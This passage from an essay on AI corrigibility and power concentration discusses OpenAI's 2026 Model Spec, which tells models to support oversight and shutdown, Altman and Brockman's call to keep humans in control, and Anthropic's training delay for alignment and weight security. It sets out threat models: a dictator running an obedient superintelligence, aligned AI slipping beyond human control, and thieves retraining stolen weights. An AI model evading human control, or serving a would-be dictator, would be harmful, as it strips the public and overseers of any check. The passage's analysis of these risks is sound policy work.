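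The first suggestion works only if nearly every developer adopts it. The third is a replaceability argument, and its strength depends on whether companies could sell powerful AI without alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods are essential for making AI predictable and useful, which supports Nielsen's claim that the research speeds up AI development. But it doesn't follow that researchers should give it up, because if rivals would soon build the same systems with less care, the world might lose the research's safety benefits and gain only a short delay.

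### What developers were aiming for in 2026

OpenAI largely favours corrigibility. Its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command for them to follow. OpenAI explained in March that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October, calls for more judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, but also for faithfulness to "human intent and oversight".

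Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new section of the spec requires the model to support people who try to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. The model may say that it disagrees with a decision. It may also point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will later want as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz contrasts these rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

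The new Spec openly favors some controllers over others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers build applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In March the company promised never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in products such as ChatGPT, which would rule out some of what happened to Grok. But that promise depends on the people who run the company, and they can change. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

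EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, agree that letting AI take charge would be a "terrible idea". On 30 November they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want developers to agree on limits and to show that their safeguards work before passing each one.

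This is a promise not to build something under certain conditions, as the narrow rule requires, but the conditions are different. Altman and Brockman are worried about people losing control, whereas the defender is worried about which people will have control. Altman and Brockman's statement also mentions that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and it warns that even a perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. If so, a dictator with a corrigible superintelligence might not control it either.

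On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model much as Anthropic can, so better security is one of the few ways a builder can influence who ends up controlling the model.

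### AI compared with a car, a bomb and a press

Most people use AI, like cars, for ordinary purposes, and a single user rarely does much harm with it. The maker of an ordinary car has no say in where it goes after the sale, but a company that runs an AI on its own computers can change how the AI treats every customer at once. The narrow rule permits cars partly because each driver controls only one, and that reason doesn't apply to such a company.

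A superintelligence would be more like a nuclear weapon in how much harm a few people could do with it. But it would offer far larger everyday benefits, such as new medicines, and it would be easier to copy, since a thief would need the weights and enough computers but no uranium. A dictator with nuclear weapons still needs police officers, tax collectors and soldiers to govern, and any of them might refuse an order, whereas an obedient AI could do their work.

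Like the printing press, AI spreads both useful knowledge and dangerous ideas, and it attracts censors. But everyone who bought the same edition of a book got roughly the same words, and the printer couldn't change them afterwards, whereas a chatbot can give two neighbours different answers to the same question without either of them knowing. Gutenberg could decide whether to build a press, but he couldn't build one that could print other books but not the *Malleus*. AI developers can try to make an AI refuse to produce such things, and they also have to decide who, if anyone, should be able to overrule it.
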